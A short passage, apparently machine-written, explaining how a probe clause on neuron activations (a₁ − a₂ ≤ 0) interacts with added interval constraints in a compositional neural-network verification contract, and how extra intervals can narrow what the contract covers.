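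The benefit depends on the two directions being related. If the probe clause were a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0, the point (1, 1) would still be allowed and the neuron's range wouldn't shrink. The engineer could then add intervals strong enough to prove the postcondition, but these would make the probe clause redundant. The engineer could confirm this by deleting the clause and rerunning the proof.

Extra intervals also narrow the contract. The first module has to guarantee them along with the probe clause, and some harmless activations may satisfy the probe clause but fall outside an interval. A person who read only the probe clause would then think the contract covered more text than it does.
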